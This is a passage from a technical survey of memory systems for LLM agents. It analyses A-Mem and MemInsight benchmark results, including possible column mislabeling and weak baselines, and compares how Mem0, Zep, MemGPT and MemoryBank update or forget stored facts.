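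A-Mem is fixed-trigger memory, because the program, rather than the model, decides when to write a note and when to look one up. Adding a message always sets off the same sequence of model calls, although the model can decline to link or revise anything during that sequence. The paper also describes a search at every interaction. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call A-Mem "agentic" and say that it doesn't require predetermined memory operations, and they criticise earlier systems for making developers decide when an agent stores and retrieves memories. A developer could offer the library's search function to an agent as a tool. The agent would then decide when to search, but the writing would still have a fixed trigger.

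### Results on LoCoMo

Xu and colleagues tested A-Mem on LoCoMo's long invented conversations with six models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, and four small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. They describe the larger, early version of the dataset, but their full-context prompts averaged 16,910 tokens, which matches the ten long conversations in common use. These are the F1 scores with GPT-4o mini, under the paper's own headings:

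| Heading in the A-Mem paper | A-Mem | MemGPT | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 27.02 | 26.65 | 25.02 |
| Multi-hop | 45.85 | 25.52 | 18.41 |
| Temporal | 12.14 | 9.15 | 12.04 |
| Open-domain | 44.65 | 41.04 | 40.36 |
| Adversarial | 50.03 | 43.29 | 69.23 |
| Tokens per question | 2,520 | 16,977 | 16,910 |

A-Mem used about 15% as many tokens per question as the full-context baseline and scored at least as well on four of the five question types. Most of its advantage was on multi-hop questions, where it scored two and a half times as high as the baseline. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the links between notes, which they say help the model with complex chains of reasoning.

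On adversarial questions, which rest on a false premise, full context led by 19 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the baselines' strength here to what the GPT models learned in training, but such knowledge seems unlikely to help with questions about invented people. A simpler explanation is that a model with the whole conversation can see that something was never mentioned, while a model with a few dozen retrieved notes can't tell whether it is missing from the conversation or only from the search results.

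With GPT-4o, A-Mem again beat full context by a wide margin in the multi-hop column, 39.41 to 9.09. But full context scored 16 points higher on adversarial questions and 13 points higher in the open-domain column.

A-Mem came first in every column with all four small models, but odd baseline results make those comparisons less informative than they look. In both families, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on every type of question when given the full context. For example, Qwen2.5 scored 40.38 on adversarial questions with 1.5 billion parameters and 16.95 with 3 billion. Larger models usually read better, so something in the set-up probably lowered their scores, such as truncated prompts or wordy answers that F1 penalises. There also appears to be at least one copying error, since the ten scores for ReadAgent, a baseline that condenses documents page by page, are identical to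 two decimal places for the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama.

Xu and colleagues also adjusted k, the number of notes retrieved, to suit A-Mem. They used 40 or 50 with the GPT models, depending on the question type, and mostly 10 with the small models. They kept k at 10 where that already gave the best result of any system. A working assistant doesn't know which benchmark category a question belongs to, and choosing k after seeing the scores tends to inflate them. The inflation may be small, since the paper shows the gains levelling off as k rises.

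#### The multi-hop label

LoCoMo's data file numbers the question types from 1 to 5, but in a different order from the one in which the LoCoMo paper describes them, as *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) documents. The A-Mem paper's column headings follow the order of the descriptions. If its scores follow the order of the numbers, four of the five columns are mislabeled.

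*Mem0* (2025), the paper on a competing memory system, reprints A-Mem's scores under different headings:

| Number | Heading in the A-Mem paper | Type in LoCoMo's data | A-Mem's F1 | Heading in the Mem0 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single-hop | Multi-hop | 27.02 | Single-hop |
| 2 | Multi-hop | Temporal | 45.85 | Temporal |
| 3 | Temporal | Open-domain | 12.14 | Multi-hop |
| 4 | Open-domain | Single-hop | 44.65 | Open-domain |
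| 5 | Adversarial | Adversarial | 50.03 | – |

The score for temporal questions is 45.85 according to both the data file's numbering and the Mem0 paper, but they differ on the other three columns that the Mem0 paper reprints. Other sources confirm the numbering. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) uses the same one, and EvalScope's *LoCoMo*, a guide to running the test, labels number 2 "temporal" in a sample question about when a character named Caroline went to a support group.

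Later runs of A-Mem mostly fit this reading. In *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), A-Mem scored 37.51 on temporal questions with Qwen3-8B, about twice the 18.55 for full context. On multi-hop questions, A-Mem scored 21.08 and full context 20.54. Temporal questions were also A-Mem's best type in *TiMem* (2026), and multi-hop questions were its worst. One exception is a run by Wu and colleagues with a different small model, in which A-Mem scored only 14.69 on temporal questions.

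A-Mem's most prominent result is therefore almost certainly about dates, and does not support the claim that linked notes double a model's performance on multi-step reasoning. Except for the adversarial heading, the other headings are too uncertain to support conclusions about individual types of question.

A-Mem's improvement on dates may simply come from giving the time with every note it retrieves. In EvalScope's sample item, the conversation took place on 8 May 2023 and the correct answer is 7 May, so the model has to work back from the date of the message. EvalScope's full-context prompt gives the date once, at the top of each session, possibly thousands of tokens away from the relevant sentence. If Xu and colleagues laid out their full-context prompt the same way, repeating the date beside each message might have closed part of the gap without any links or revisions.

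#### The MemGPT baseline

MemGPT's prompts averaged 16,977 tokens with GPT-4o mini, 67 more than the full-context baseline, and the difference was between 40 and 77 tokens for all six models. The prompts evidently contained the whole conversation. If the MemGPT agent had moved old messages out of its context window and searched for a few of them, its prompts would normally have been much shorter, and their length would have varied with the model's choices.

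This could have happened even with a faithful copy of MemGPT. GPT-4o mini has a window of 128,000 tokens, and a LoCoMo conversation fills only 13% of it, far below either of MemGPT's example thresholds. The program would therefore not have needed to remove anything. To test the paging, Xu and colleagues would have needed to set a much lower limit or use longer conversations. Their results probably provide very little evidence about virtual context.

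The scores also depend heavily on factors other than the memory system. MemGPT and the full-context baseline apparently gave GPT-4o mini nearly the same text, but they scored 43.29 and 69.23 on adversarial questions. This 26-point difference is larger than most of the differences between memory systems in the paper, and the wording of the prompt or the form of the answers may account for it.

Wu and colleagues rebuilt A-Mem and MemGPT and ran them under the same settings. A-Mem did better on LoCoMo, while MemGPT did better on a longer test.

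### What links and revision contribute

Xu and colleagues also ran an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Using GPT-4o mini, they compared the complete system with one version that never revised old notes and another that neither linked nor revised notes. The table again uses the paper's headings, although the multi-hop column almost certainly holds the results for the temporal questions.

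| Version | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Temporal | Open-domain | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 9.65 | 24.55 | 7.77 | 13.28 | 15.32 |
| Notes and links | 21.35 | 31.24 | 10.13 | 39.17 | 44.16 |
| Notes, links and revision | 27.02 | 45.85 | 12.14 | 44.65 | 50.03 |

Links and revision both raised the score in every column. Revision helped most in the multi-hop column, where it added nearly 15 points. Links accounted for most of the improvement in the open-domain and adversarial columns, where adding them to the notes roughly tripled the score.

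However, the notes-only version did surprisingly badly, scoring 13.28 in the open-domain column, a third of the full-context baseline's 40.36. It still stored every message in full, with keywords, tags and a description, and searched by embedding. That is close to ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, which did about as well as full context in *Rethinking How to Remember*, with an average F1 of 22.10 against 21.51. Either the generated text made the search worse, or the versions differed in some other way.

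Links may improve A-Mem's scores partly by giving the model more text to read, if the program adds linked notes to the search results. Retrieving more notes raises the scores up to a point, so increasing k, the number of notes retrieved, might have produced some of the same improvement without links. A fairer comparison would give the versions with and without links the same number of retrieved tokens.

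The benefit of revision is also hard to explain if the column holds questions about dates. Revision doesn't change a note's time or original words, so it could help only indirectly, by making the right note easier to find or by writing a useful date into a description. Xu and colleagues didn't test A-Mem on plain messages without generated keywords, tags and descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether those parts are worth adding.

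As further evidence, the paper plots the notes' embeddings, which form tighter clusters in A-Mem than in the notes-only version. But the model gives related notes similar tags and descriptions, and the embeddings include that text, so some clustering would occur even if it didn't help find answers.

### Results on DialSim

Xu and colleagues' second test was DialSim, a set of questions about the scripts of *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Some questions come from fan quizzes, and others were generated from records of how facts in the shows change over time. According to the paper, the material covers 1,300 sessions over five years and contains about 350,000 tokens, about twenty times the length of a LoCoMo conversation.

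| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| A-Mem | 3.45 |
| Full context | 2.55 |
| MemGPT | 1.18 |

Xu and colleagues describe A-Mem's result as a 35% improvement over full context, which is correct as a ratio but amounts to 0.9 points on a scale of 100. By F1, all three systems failed almost completely. A score of 3 could mean that the model was nearly always wrong or that it gave long answers to questions with one-word references, and the average does not show which. The name "full context" may also be misleading. If the researchers used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, 350,000 tokens would not have fit in the window, and the model must have read only part of the scripts.

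A memory system should be most useful when the history is too long for the model's context window. DialSim was the only test in the A-Mem paper that might have included such a history, and the scores are too low to show whether the notes helped.

### The cost of writing notes

The token counts in the LoCoMo table cover only answering questions. A-Mem also uses tokens whenever it saves a message, and published comparisons often omit these tokens. *Hierarchical Graph Memory for LLM Agents with Path-level Localization and Rewrite* (2026), for example, counts only the tokens used in the final call that produces the answer.

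Xu and colleagues report that A-Mem uses about 1,200 tokens per "memory operation", 85% to 93% fewer than the baselines. Those percentages match the tokens A-Mem used to answer a question (2,520 with GPT-4o mini and 1,216 with GPT-4o), so the 1,200 figure probably describes reading from memory rather than writing to it.

It is still a reasonable guess for a write, and may be too low. A note like Dave's, with its generated text, takes more than 100 tokens. Ten neighbours of that length would use over 1,000 tokens before counting the instructions, the new note and the model's output. If each of about 600 turns in a LoCoMo conversation becomes a note at 1,200 tokens, the costs with GPT-4o mini are:

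writing: 600 × 1,200 = 720,000 tokens

saving per question: 16,910 − 2,520 = 14,390 tokens

break-even: 720,000 / 14,390 ≈ 50 questions

The calculation assumes that input and output tokens cost the same, that the same model writes the notes and answers the questions, and that the provider gives no discount for repeated text. If a write took 2,400 tokens, A-Mem would need about 100 questions to break even. A-Mem would cost less in either case on LoCoMo, which has about 199 questions per conversation according to Wu and colleagues, but people rarely ask 50 questions about one old conversation.

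A longer history doesn't greatly reduce the number of questions needed to offset the tokens A-Mem uses for writing, because those tokens grow with the history. A-Mem processes 1,200 tokens to store a turn of about 28 tokens, or roughly 43 tokens for every token of conversation. Even with a very long history, it would need about 43 questions to offset them.

Caching changes the result. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for a repeated conversation, the full context costs about as much as 1,700 uncached tokens per question. A-Mem's 2,520 tokens are mostly notes selected for that question, so they benefit much less from caching. On these figures, A-Mem costs more per question than reading the full conversation and never recovers the cost of writing its notes. With GPT-4o's shorter prompts, it would recover that cost only after about 1,500 questions.

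A-Mem compares better in a continuing conversation, where an assistant without a memory system has to reread the history before every reply, not just when someone asks about the past. Suppose A-Mem writes two notes per exchange, one for the user's message and one for the reply, and retrieves 2,520 tokens of notes each time. It then uses 4,920 tokens per exchange, however long the history becomes. Rereading the full history costs more once the history passes about 4,900 tokens, or about 49,000 with caching.

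Writing notes also takes time, and Xu and colleagues report an average processing time of 5.4 seconds with GPT-4o mini. If that is the time per note, importing a 600-turn conversation takes 54 minutes. The program can't easily process the turns in parallel because each note depends on the ones before it. A live assistant could write its notes after replying, so the user wouldn't have to wait.

Searching the notes is much faster, though probably not as fast as the paper suggests. Xu and colleagues report 3.7 microseconds to search a million notes, whose embeddings take up about 1.5 gigabytes. Comparing a query with all of them in that time would require reading about 400 terabytes per second, far more than a single processor can. The measurement may have left out part of the search, or the units may be wrong. Either way, the model calls account for nearly all of A-Mem's running time.

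## Labels that make past exchanges easier to find: MemInsight

In MemInsight, a model labels each exchange as it arrives, and a later search compares these labels with labels made from the question. The system doesn't link or rewrite what it has stored. *MemInsight* (Salama, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon Web Services, calls the labels "augmentations". Each one is an attribute-value pair, such as the attribute "event" with the value "charity race". The model also makes up the attribute names, whereas in A-Mem it fills in the same fields for every note.

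### What the labels contain

The paper's example is a LoCoMo conversation in which Melanie tells Caroline that she ran a charity race for mental health last Saturday and found it rewarding. Caroline replies that she is proud of her, and Melanie says that she is starting to realise how important self-care is. The model labels the conversation at two levels of detail:

| What the labels describe | Event | Emotion | Other labels |
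|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie's first message | charity race for mental health | rewarding | time: "last Saturday"; topic: mental health |
| Melanie, over the whole session | ran charity race for mental health | rewarding | intent: thinking about self-care |
| Caroline, over the whole session | raising mental health awareness | proud | – |

Labels for a single turn keep details such as the time, while labels for a session describe more broadly what each speaker did, felt and wanted.

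The model can also label something mentioned in a conversation, such as a film, with its director, genre and year of release. It takes these labels from what it already knows about the film, as the prompt for films instructs, and not from the conversation.

In the paper's notation, a model F reads a dialogue D and returns a set A of attributes a and values v. The program then stores each set of labels with the text m that it describes:

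A = F(D) = {(a₁, v₁), (a₂, v₂), …}

M = {(A₁, m₁), (A₂, m₂), …}

Salama and colleagues tested two ways of ordering the labels. "Basic" labels come in arbitrary order, while "priority" labels are sorted from most to least relevant.

### Searching by label

Suppose someone asks, "When did Melanie run the charity race?" A model first works out whom the question is about and which attributes to look for, which gives a set of query labels, A_Q. The program can use them as a filter, keeping only memories with matching labels:

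R_attr(A_Q, M) = Top-k {(Aᵢ, mᵢ) | match(A_Q, Aᵢ)}

Salama and colleagues say that labels should be "matching or related", but they don't explain how the program decides this or which k memories it picks when more than k match. Filtering also depends on the model using attributes consistently. When they had a model label 9,687 films, it gave nearly all of them a genre but only 61% a director. A search by director would miss any of that director's films among the rest.

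The alternative is to compare embeddings of the labels and return the k memories with the highest similarity:

sim(A_Q, Aᵢ) = (φ(A_Q) · φ(Aᵢ)) / (|φ(A_Q)| × |φ(Aᵢ)|)

R_embed(A_Q, M) = Top-k {(Aᵢ, mᵢ), ranked by sim(A_Q, Aᵢ)}

This is ordinary cosine similarity, where φ turns a set of labels into one embedding. It can match "charity race" with "fundraising run", which an exact filter would miss. The answering model receives the original turn, but the search uses only the labels, so it can't find a turn by a detail that the labels leave out. A-Mem avoids this problem by embedding the message together with the generated text.

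Salama and colleagues compute φ by embedding each attribute-value pair separately and averaging the results. The order of the labels doesn't affect this average. For example, the embeddings (6, 0, 0) and (0, 8, 0) average to (3, 4, 0) in either order. Sorting the labels by relevance therefore can't improve this kind of search unless it also changes which labels the model writes.

MemInsight also has a "comprehensive" mode, in which the program gives the model every memory with its labels attached. The labels may help the model interpret the text, but the prompt becomes longer.

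### Results on LoCoMo

In the question-answering test, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, answered LoCoMo's questions using five retrieved turns. Salama and colleagues compared MemInsight with Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a 2020 embedding search that uses no labels. The table gives the results for the best version of MemInsight, in which Claude 3 Sonnet also wrote the labels and ranked them by relevance.

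| Heading in the MemInsight paper | Probable type | Questions | Recall@5, DPR | Recall@5, MemInsight | F1, DPR | F1, MemInsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | Multi-hop | 282 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| Multi-hop | Temporal | 321 | 31.4 | 75.1 | 9.0 | 15.8 |
| Temporal | Open-domain | 96 | 15.4 | 32.6 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Open-domain | Single-hop | 841 | 15.4 | 70.9 | 12.0 | 19.7 |
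| Adversarial | Adversarial | 446 | 34.9 | 49.7 | 89.9 | 75.3 |
| Overall | | 1,986 | 26.5 | 60.5 | 28.7 | 30.1 |

Overall recall rose by 34 percentage points, to more than twice the baseline, but F1 rose by only 1.4 points.

The second column is there because the paper appears to mislabel its headings in the same way as the A-Mem paper. Its overall scores make it possible to check this. If the headings were right, MemInsight's overall recall, weighted by the number of questions of each type, would be 47.3%. If the types are in the order of LoCoMo's data file, it is 60.5%, exactly the published figure. The largest improvement in F1, from 12.0 to 19.7, is listed under "open-domain" but is therefore almost certainly on single-hop questions. The match also suggests that Salama and colleagues used the usual ten conversations, although their paper mentions 30.

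The baseline's five recall scores don't match its published overall figure in either order. They give about 22%, not 26.5%. The row contains 15.4 twice, so one of these may be a copying error. A score of about 25 under "open-domain" would produce the published figure.

More importantly, MemInsight differed from the DPR baseline in its embedding model as well as its labels. It searched with Amazon's Titan, which is several years newer than DPR. Salama and colleagues didn't report a search of the unlabelled turns with Titan, so some of the 34 points may come from the better embedding model. Weak baselines are common in this field. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, reviewed 14 earlier papers and found that several had weakened plain retrieval, for example by returning too few passages or by skipping the usual second ranking of the results.

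The comparison between basic and priority labels is cleaner because both used Titan. Priority labels raised recall from 48.8% to 60.5%. If the program averaged the embeddings here too, the sorting can't have caused the gain. But the basic prompt told the model to leave out the speaker's name, while the priority prompt told it to include the person's name as a label. Since LoCoMo's questions are usually about a named person, this difference alone could explain much of the gain.

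#### Why finding the passage wasn't enough

Across the four answerable question types, weighted by number of questions, recall rose from about 19% to 64%, while F1 rose from 11.0 to 17.4. Even when MemInsight found the right turn, Claude 3 Sonnet often gave an answer that shared few words with the reference answer.

The full-context baseline suggests that search was no longer the main obstacle. Given the whole conversation, Claude 3 Sonnet needed no search but still scored only 19.2 on the same questions, and with five well-chosen turns it came within two points of that. GPT-4o mini scored 40.36 with the full context in the A-Mem paper, on what are probably the single-hop questions, against 26.0 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Longer answers may explain part of the difference, since F1 penalises extra words.

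Dates may have been a particular problem for MemInsight, which found the needed turns for about 75% of the questions that are probably temporal but scored only 15.8 in F1 on them. Melanie's race has the time label "last Saturday", which doesn't identify the day without the date of the conversation. The priority prompt gives the labelling model only one turn, so the model couldn't have worked out the date unless that turn included it. A-Mem stores a time with every note and scored 45.85 on what are almost certainly the same questions, though with a different model.

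Recall and F1 were also only loosely related when the labelling model changed. With labels written by Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than Claude 3 Sonnet, recall was 48.9%, almost 12 points lower than with Sonnet's labels. Overall F1 was 30.0 with Mistral's labels and 30.1 with Sonnet's.

#### Questions that have no answer

The other part of the explanation is the adversarial questions, where F1 fell from 89.9 to 75.3. They make up 22% of the test. The changes contribute to the overall score as follows:

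answerable questions: +4.9 points

adversarial questions: 446 / 1,986 × (75.3 − 89.9) ≈ −3.3 points

The loss on adversarial questions thus cancelled about two thirds of the gain on the others. (The net gain of 1.6 is slightly above the published 1.4.)

The scoring helps to explain how a poor search could score 89.9. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025), an answer to an adversarial question earns full marks if it contains the phrase "no information available" and zero otherwise. A model whose search rarely finds anything relevant has good reason to say that it has no information, which is always correct on these questions. If Salama and colleagues scored answers the same way, a program that replied "no information available" to every question would get about 22.5 overall, well above the 8.5 they report for ReadAgent and the 6.2 for MemoryBank.

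A better search can make the same model more likely to answer a question that has no answer. Suppose the question is what Caroline realised after her charity race. Melanie ran the race, not Caroline, so the correct response is that there is no such information. If a poor search returned five unrelated turns, the model would decline to answer. A good search returns Melanie's message about the race and her remark about self-care, so the model has a plausible answer available and must notice that the wrong person is speaking. MemInsight's first step doesn't help, because its prompt has the model identify whom the question is about and what to look for, but not check whether the question's premise is true.

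The paper's other results fit this explanation. In the table below, the F1 scores for answerable questions are averages weighted by the number of questions, and recall is the share of adversarial questions for which the search found the associated turn.

| What Claude 3 Sonnet received | Recall@5, adversarial | F1, adversarial | F1, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five turns found by DPR | 34.9 | 89.9 | 11.0 |
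| Five turns, ranked labels by Llama 3 | 28.7 | 82.7 | 14.4 |
| Five turns, unranked labels by Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.7 | 82.1 | 14.4 |
| Five turns, ranked labels by Mistral 7B | 36.7 | 81.2 | 15.4 |
| Five turns, ranked labels by Claude 3 Sonnet | 49.7 | 75.3 | 17.4 |
| Turns found by filtering on attributes | – | 58.3 | 20.7 |
| The whole conversation | 100 | 45.3 | 19.2 |

Among the four versions that searched by embedded labels, the score on adversarial questions fell each time recall on them rose. Across the whole table, versions that did better on answerable questions nearly always did worse on adversarial ones. The simplest explanation is that the model was more willing to answer when it had more relevant text, whether or not an answer existed. Salama and colleagues could have tested this by reporting how often each version declined to answer an answerable question.

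The pattern may not hold for other models, since GPT-4o mini did better on adversarial questions when given the whole conversation than when given A-Mem's notes. But it had plenty of related text in both cases, and the instructions about when to decline to answer may have mattered more than the amount of text.

Some papers, including *ContextFact* (2026) and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026), leave out the adversarial questions, so they couldn't have detected this trade-off. The latter omits them partly because most of its baselines don't support them. Without those questions, MemInsight's results would show only a rise in F1 from 11.0 to 17.4. The omission matters because when people consult an assistant about their own past, inventing an answer can be worse than failing to find one.

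### Recommending films

Salama and colleagues also tested MemInsight on LLM-REDIAL, a 2024 dataset of about 10,000 conversations about film recommendations, which its creators wrote with language models from records of users' behaviour. They took 200 conversations, hid the title of the recommended film and everything after it, and had a model suggest films. The memory contained an average of 144 films from the user's history. An LLM judge then rated how persuasive the suggestions were, compared with the film that the conversation had actually recommended. These are the results with Claude 3 Sonnet:

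| Version | Films supplied | Exact match in ten suggestions | Unpersuasive | Partly persuasive | Highly persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All films, no labels | 144 | 1.5% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 13.0% |
| Filtered by attribute | 15 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Found by embedding | 10 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| All films, with labels | 144 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 74.0% | 12.0% |

The abstract's claim that MemInsight makes recommendations up to 14% more persuasive apparently refers to the drop in the share of unpersuasive recommendations, from 16% to 2%. The number of exact matches hardly changed. The best version found the hidden film in five of the 200 conversations, and each of the others found it in three.

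The percentages don't add up to 100 because the judge sometimes failed to give a rating. This happened for 7% of recommendations made without labels and 18.5% of those made from the ten films found by embedding. If all the unrated recommendations were unpersuasive, the embedding version would have done no better than the baseline on this measure. The filtered version's result is more certain, since at most 8% of its recommendations could have been unpersuasive.

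The model needed only about a tenth of the films to make suggestions that the judge rated at least as highly as those made with all of them. It's unclear whether it needed labels to choose those films, because no version searched the films without labels or picked ten at random. Every version produced few exact matches, so the user's history may not have helped much in predicting the film.

### Event summaries and the accuracy of labels

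In a third test, models summarised the main events in LoCoMo conversations, and an LLM judge scored the summaries for relevance, coherence and consistency. When labels for single turns replaced the dialogue, Mistral 7B's relevance score fell from 3.39 to 2.54 and its consistency score from 4.10 to 2.49. When Mistral had both the dialogue and the labels, the scores rose to 4.30 and 4.60. Claude 3 Sonnet's scores changed much less in either case.

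Better labels also helped a weaker summariser. Llama 3 scored 2.03 for relevance without labels, 2.45 with its own labels and 3.15 with labels written by Claude 3 Sonnet.

Salama and colleagues then used DeepEval, a testing tool, to check Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for invented content. They report that the dialogue directly supported 99.14% of the labels and that the rest were too general rather than wrong. One of their own examples contradicts this, because the model gave Evan the label "hobby: hiking" when it was Sam who used to love hiking. The input in that example is also a list of one-sentence observations about each speaker, not the dialogue itself. LoCoMo supplies observations of this kind, according to *MemMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking agents' memories. A label could agree with such a list and still repeat a mistake in it.

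A label on the wrong person is rare by this count, but it is the kind of error that would lead a model to accept a false premise about Evan's hiking. The check also can't detect omissions. A model that wrote only "topic: health" for Melanie's race would pass, though that label would hardly help anyone find the race. The figure doesn't apply to other models either, since the paper shows Llama 3 and Mistral adding details that weren't in the dialogue.

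### What the design leaves out

MemInsight only adds to its store, with no rule for changing a label, merging two memories or deleting one, although Salama and colleagues liken it to the way people continuously refresh what they have in mind. If Maya's sister moves, "home: Madrid" stays in the store next to "home: Lisbon", and nothing marks the old label as out of date. Labels could make such conflicts easier to find, since a program can look for the same attribute with different values, but only if the model used the same attribute name both times.

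MemInsight is fixed-trigger memory. "Autonomous" in the paper's title refers to the model choosing the labels. The program controls when labels are written and runs the search whenever a question arrives, so an agent can't skip a trivial message or try a second query.

The paper gives no token counts or running times. The priority prompt handles one turn at a time, so a LoCoMo conversation of 600 turns needs about 600 model calls before anyone asks a question, plus one more to label each question. Unlike A-Mem's notes, the labels for one turn don't depend on those for earlier turns, so a program could write them in parallel.

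It is unclear whether anyone has reproduced or extended these results, although Amazon released the code. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), a paper on false memories in agents, cites MemInsight, but Bao and colleagues left it out of their comparison of twelve memory systems. They did test a related idea by adding model-written summaries to a search over raw conversation text. Accuracy on questions that mainly required finding a passage barely changed, from 67.9% to 67.5%. Their search already retrieved 128 passages and had a second model choose the best 15, so the summaries may have had little room to improve the results. Labels could still help a simpler search like MemInsight's.

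## Updating, merging and forgetting stored facts

People move, change jobs and change their minds, so much of what a memory system stores eventually goes out of date. MemGPT, A-Mem and MemInsight handle these changes differently. When a user who has moved asks for a dentist, the difference can determine whether the assistant searches their old city or their new one.

### A change of address in three systems

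Suppose Maya tells her assistant on 4 August, "I live in Leeds." On 20 September she writes, "My boxes finally reached Lisbon, nearly three weeks after I did." Two days later she asks, "Can you find me a dentist nearby?" She doesn't name a city in her question, and her message about the boxes only implies that she has moved.

In MemGPT, the program saves all three messages in recall storage. The model can also write "Lives in Leeds" in working context, the part of the prompt it can edit, and change this to "Lives in Lisbon" in September. The right city is then in the prompt when Maya asks about a dentist. But the model may treat the September message as small talk and leave Leeds in place, or add Lisbon without removing Leeds. If it never recorded either city, it has to search the saved messages, and a query such as "where Maya lives" matches "I live in Leeds" better than a remark about boxes.

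A-Mem's program writes a note for each message. If the Leeds note is among the nearest neighbours of the September note, the model can change the Leeds note's description to "Maya lived in Leeds before moving to Lisbon", while her original words stay the same. When she asks about a dentist, the program searches for notes similar to her question, which isn't especially close to either note. If the search returns both, the model can use their dates to work out which city is current. If it returns only the Leeds note, the model can still see from the revised description that Maya moved to Lisbon. Without that revision, it would probably look for a dentist in Leeds.

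MemInsight probably labels the August message "home: Leeds". It might label the September message "home: Lisbon" or "event: delivery of boxes". In the latter case, a search for the attribute "home" finds only Leeds. A search by embedding may find both messages, but the model can't identify the newer one unless it also receives a date, which the labels don't always include.

| | MemGPT | A-Mem | MemInsight |
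|---|---|---|---|
| Unit stored | Each message, plus any facts and notes that the model writes | One note per message, with generated keywords, tags and a description | One turn or session, with its labels |
| What triggers writing | The program for messages, the model for facts and notes | The program, at every message | The program, at every turn |
| How facts change | The model edits working context | The model rewrites the descriptions and tags of nearby notes | They don't |
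| What the system deletes | Text in working context that the model replaces | Old descriptions and tags, when new ones replace them | Nothing |
| Model calls per message, besides the reply | One for each memory function the model uses, and one when the program renews the summary | Two in the released code | One to label the turn, and one more to label a question |

### Four ways to handle a change

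Other memory systems have more explicit rules for facts that change or fall out of use.

#### Overwriting the old fact

The system in *Mem0* processes messages in pairs, usually one from the user and one from the assistant. A model reads the pair together with a summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages, and extracts the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the program finds the ten most similar memories in the store. The model then chooses one of four operations:

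| Operation | When the model should choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | No stored memory has the same meaning | Store "Maya has a dog" |
| Update | The fact adds detail to a stored memory | Change "Lives in Leeds" to "Lives in Leeds, near the university" |
| Delete | The fact contradicts a stored memory | Remove "Lives in Leeds" |
| Do nothing | The store already has the fact, or it is irrelevant | Ignore a second mention of the dog |

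The paper's printed algorithm deletes a contradicted memory without adding the fact that contradicted it. An agent that followed it literally would delete Leeds after receiving the news about Lisbon, leaving no address stored for Maya. A working version also has to add the new city, perhaps by treating deletion and addition as separate operations.

Overwriting keeps the store small and leaves only one city for a search to find. But it also erases the history, so the assistant can no longer say where Maya used to live. If she writes that she is in Lisbon for a week and the model mistakes this for a move, the program permanently deletes her correct address.

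Mem0, the company that develops the system of the same name, abandoned this method in April 2026. According to its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwriting sometimes erased key information and deletion sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The new version only adds facts. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it keeps both cities, so the assistant can also understand a reference to "your old neighborhood". It extracts facts with one model call instead of two, which roughly halves the time needed.

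Mem0 also reports better accuracy. On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, the score for updated facts rose from 79.5% to 93.6%. The release also added keyword and entity matching to the search and started storing facts stated by the assistant, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping old facts. On BEAM, a test with histories of 1 million and 10 million tokens, the new version scored only 35.7% and 32.5% on resolving contradictions.

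Keeping both cities postpones the decision until someone asks a question. The search then has to rank Lisbon above Leeds, or the model has to choose between them. The store also grows indefinitely. Mem0 advises developers who need to limit its size to set expiry dates or clean it up periodically.

#### Keeping the old fact with an end date

Zep, the system that Rasmussen and colleagues compared with MemGPT, stores facts in a graph. Each person, place or thing is a node, and each fact is an edge between two nodes, such as "lives in" between Maya and Leeds. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), the graph also holds the raw messages and summaries of clusters of related nodes. When a new fact arrives, according to Neo4j's *Graphiti*, Zep's graph engine looks for older facts that may conflict with it, searching by meaning, by keyword and through the graph. If it finds a contradiction, it marks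 the old fact as no longer valid instead of deleting it.

Every fact has four times attached. Two record when it was true in the world, and two record when the system learned it and when the system stopped treating it as current. For Maya's move, they might be:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya lives in Leeds | Unknown | 1 September | 4 August | 20 September |
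| Maya lives in Lisbon | 1 September | – | 20 September | – |

On 10 September, Maya lived in Lisbon, but the system still listed her as living in Leeds. If the assistant booked her an appointment in Leeds that day, a developer could use the four timestamps to explain the mistake. With only one date per fact, the developer couldn't tell whether the assistant had ignored the move or hadn't yet been told about it.

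This method keeps every stored fact, so the store keeps growing, and it works only if the model recognises the contradiction. The model has to infer "lives in Lisbon" from a remark about boxes before it can compare that with the stored fact about Leeds. The dates also have to affect the answer. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) claims that Zep ignores time when it retrieves facts. If so, a search could return the expired address, and the answering model would have to notice the end date itself.

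It isn't always obvious which of two conflicting statements to believe. Suppose Maya later says, "I'm back home in Leeds." She may have moved again, or she may be visiting and still think of Leeds as home. The system in *MemoryLACE* (2026) uses separate links for repeated statements, changes in a known order and unresolved contradictions. It can then give the model both statements, marked as contradictory, rather than choose one in advance.

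#### Letting unused memories fade

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, based their rule on the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is the fraction of a memory that remains, t is the time since the system stored or last recalled it, and S is its strength. S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to 0, which makes the system less likely to forget the memory. Zhong and colleagues don't specify a unit of time. If the unit is a day, a memory that the system never recalls falls to 37% after one day and 0.1% after a week. A memory that the system has recalled nine times is still at 50% a week after the last recall.

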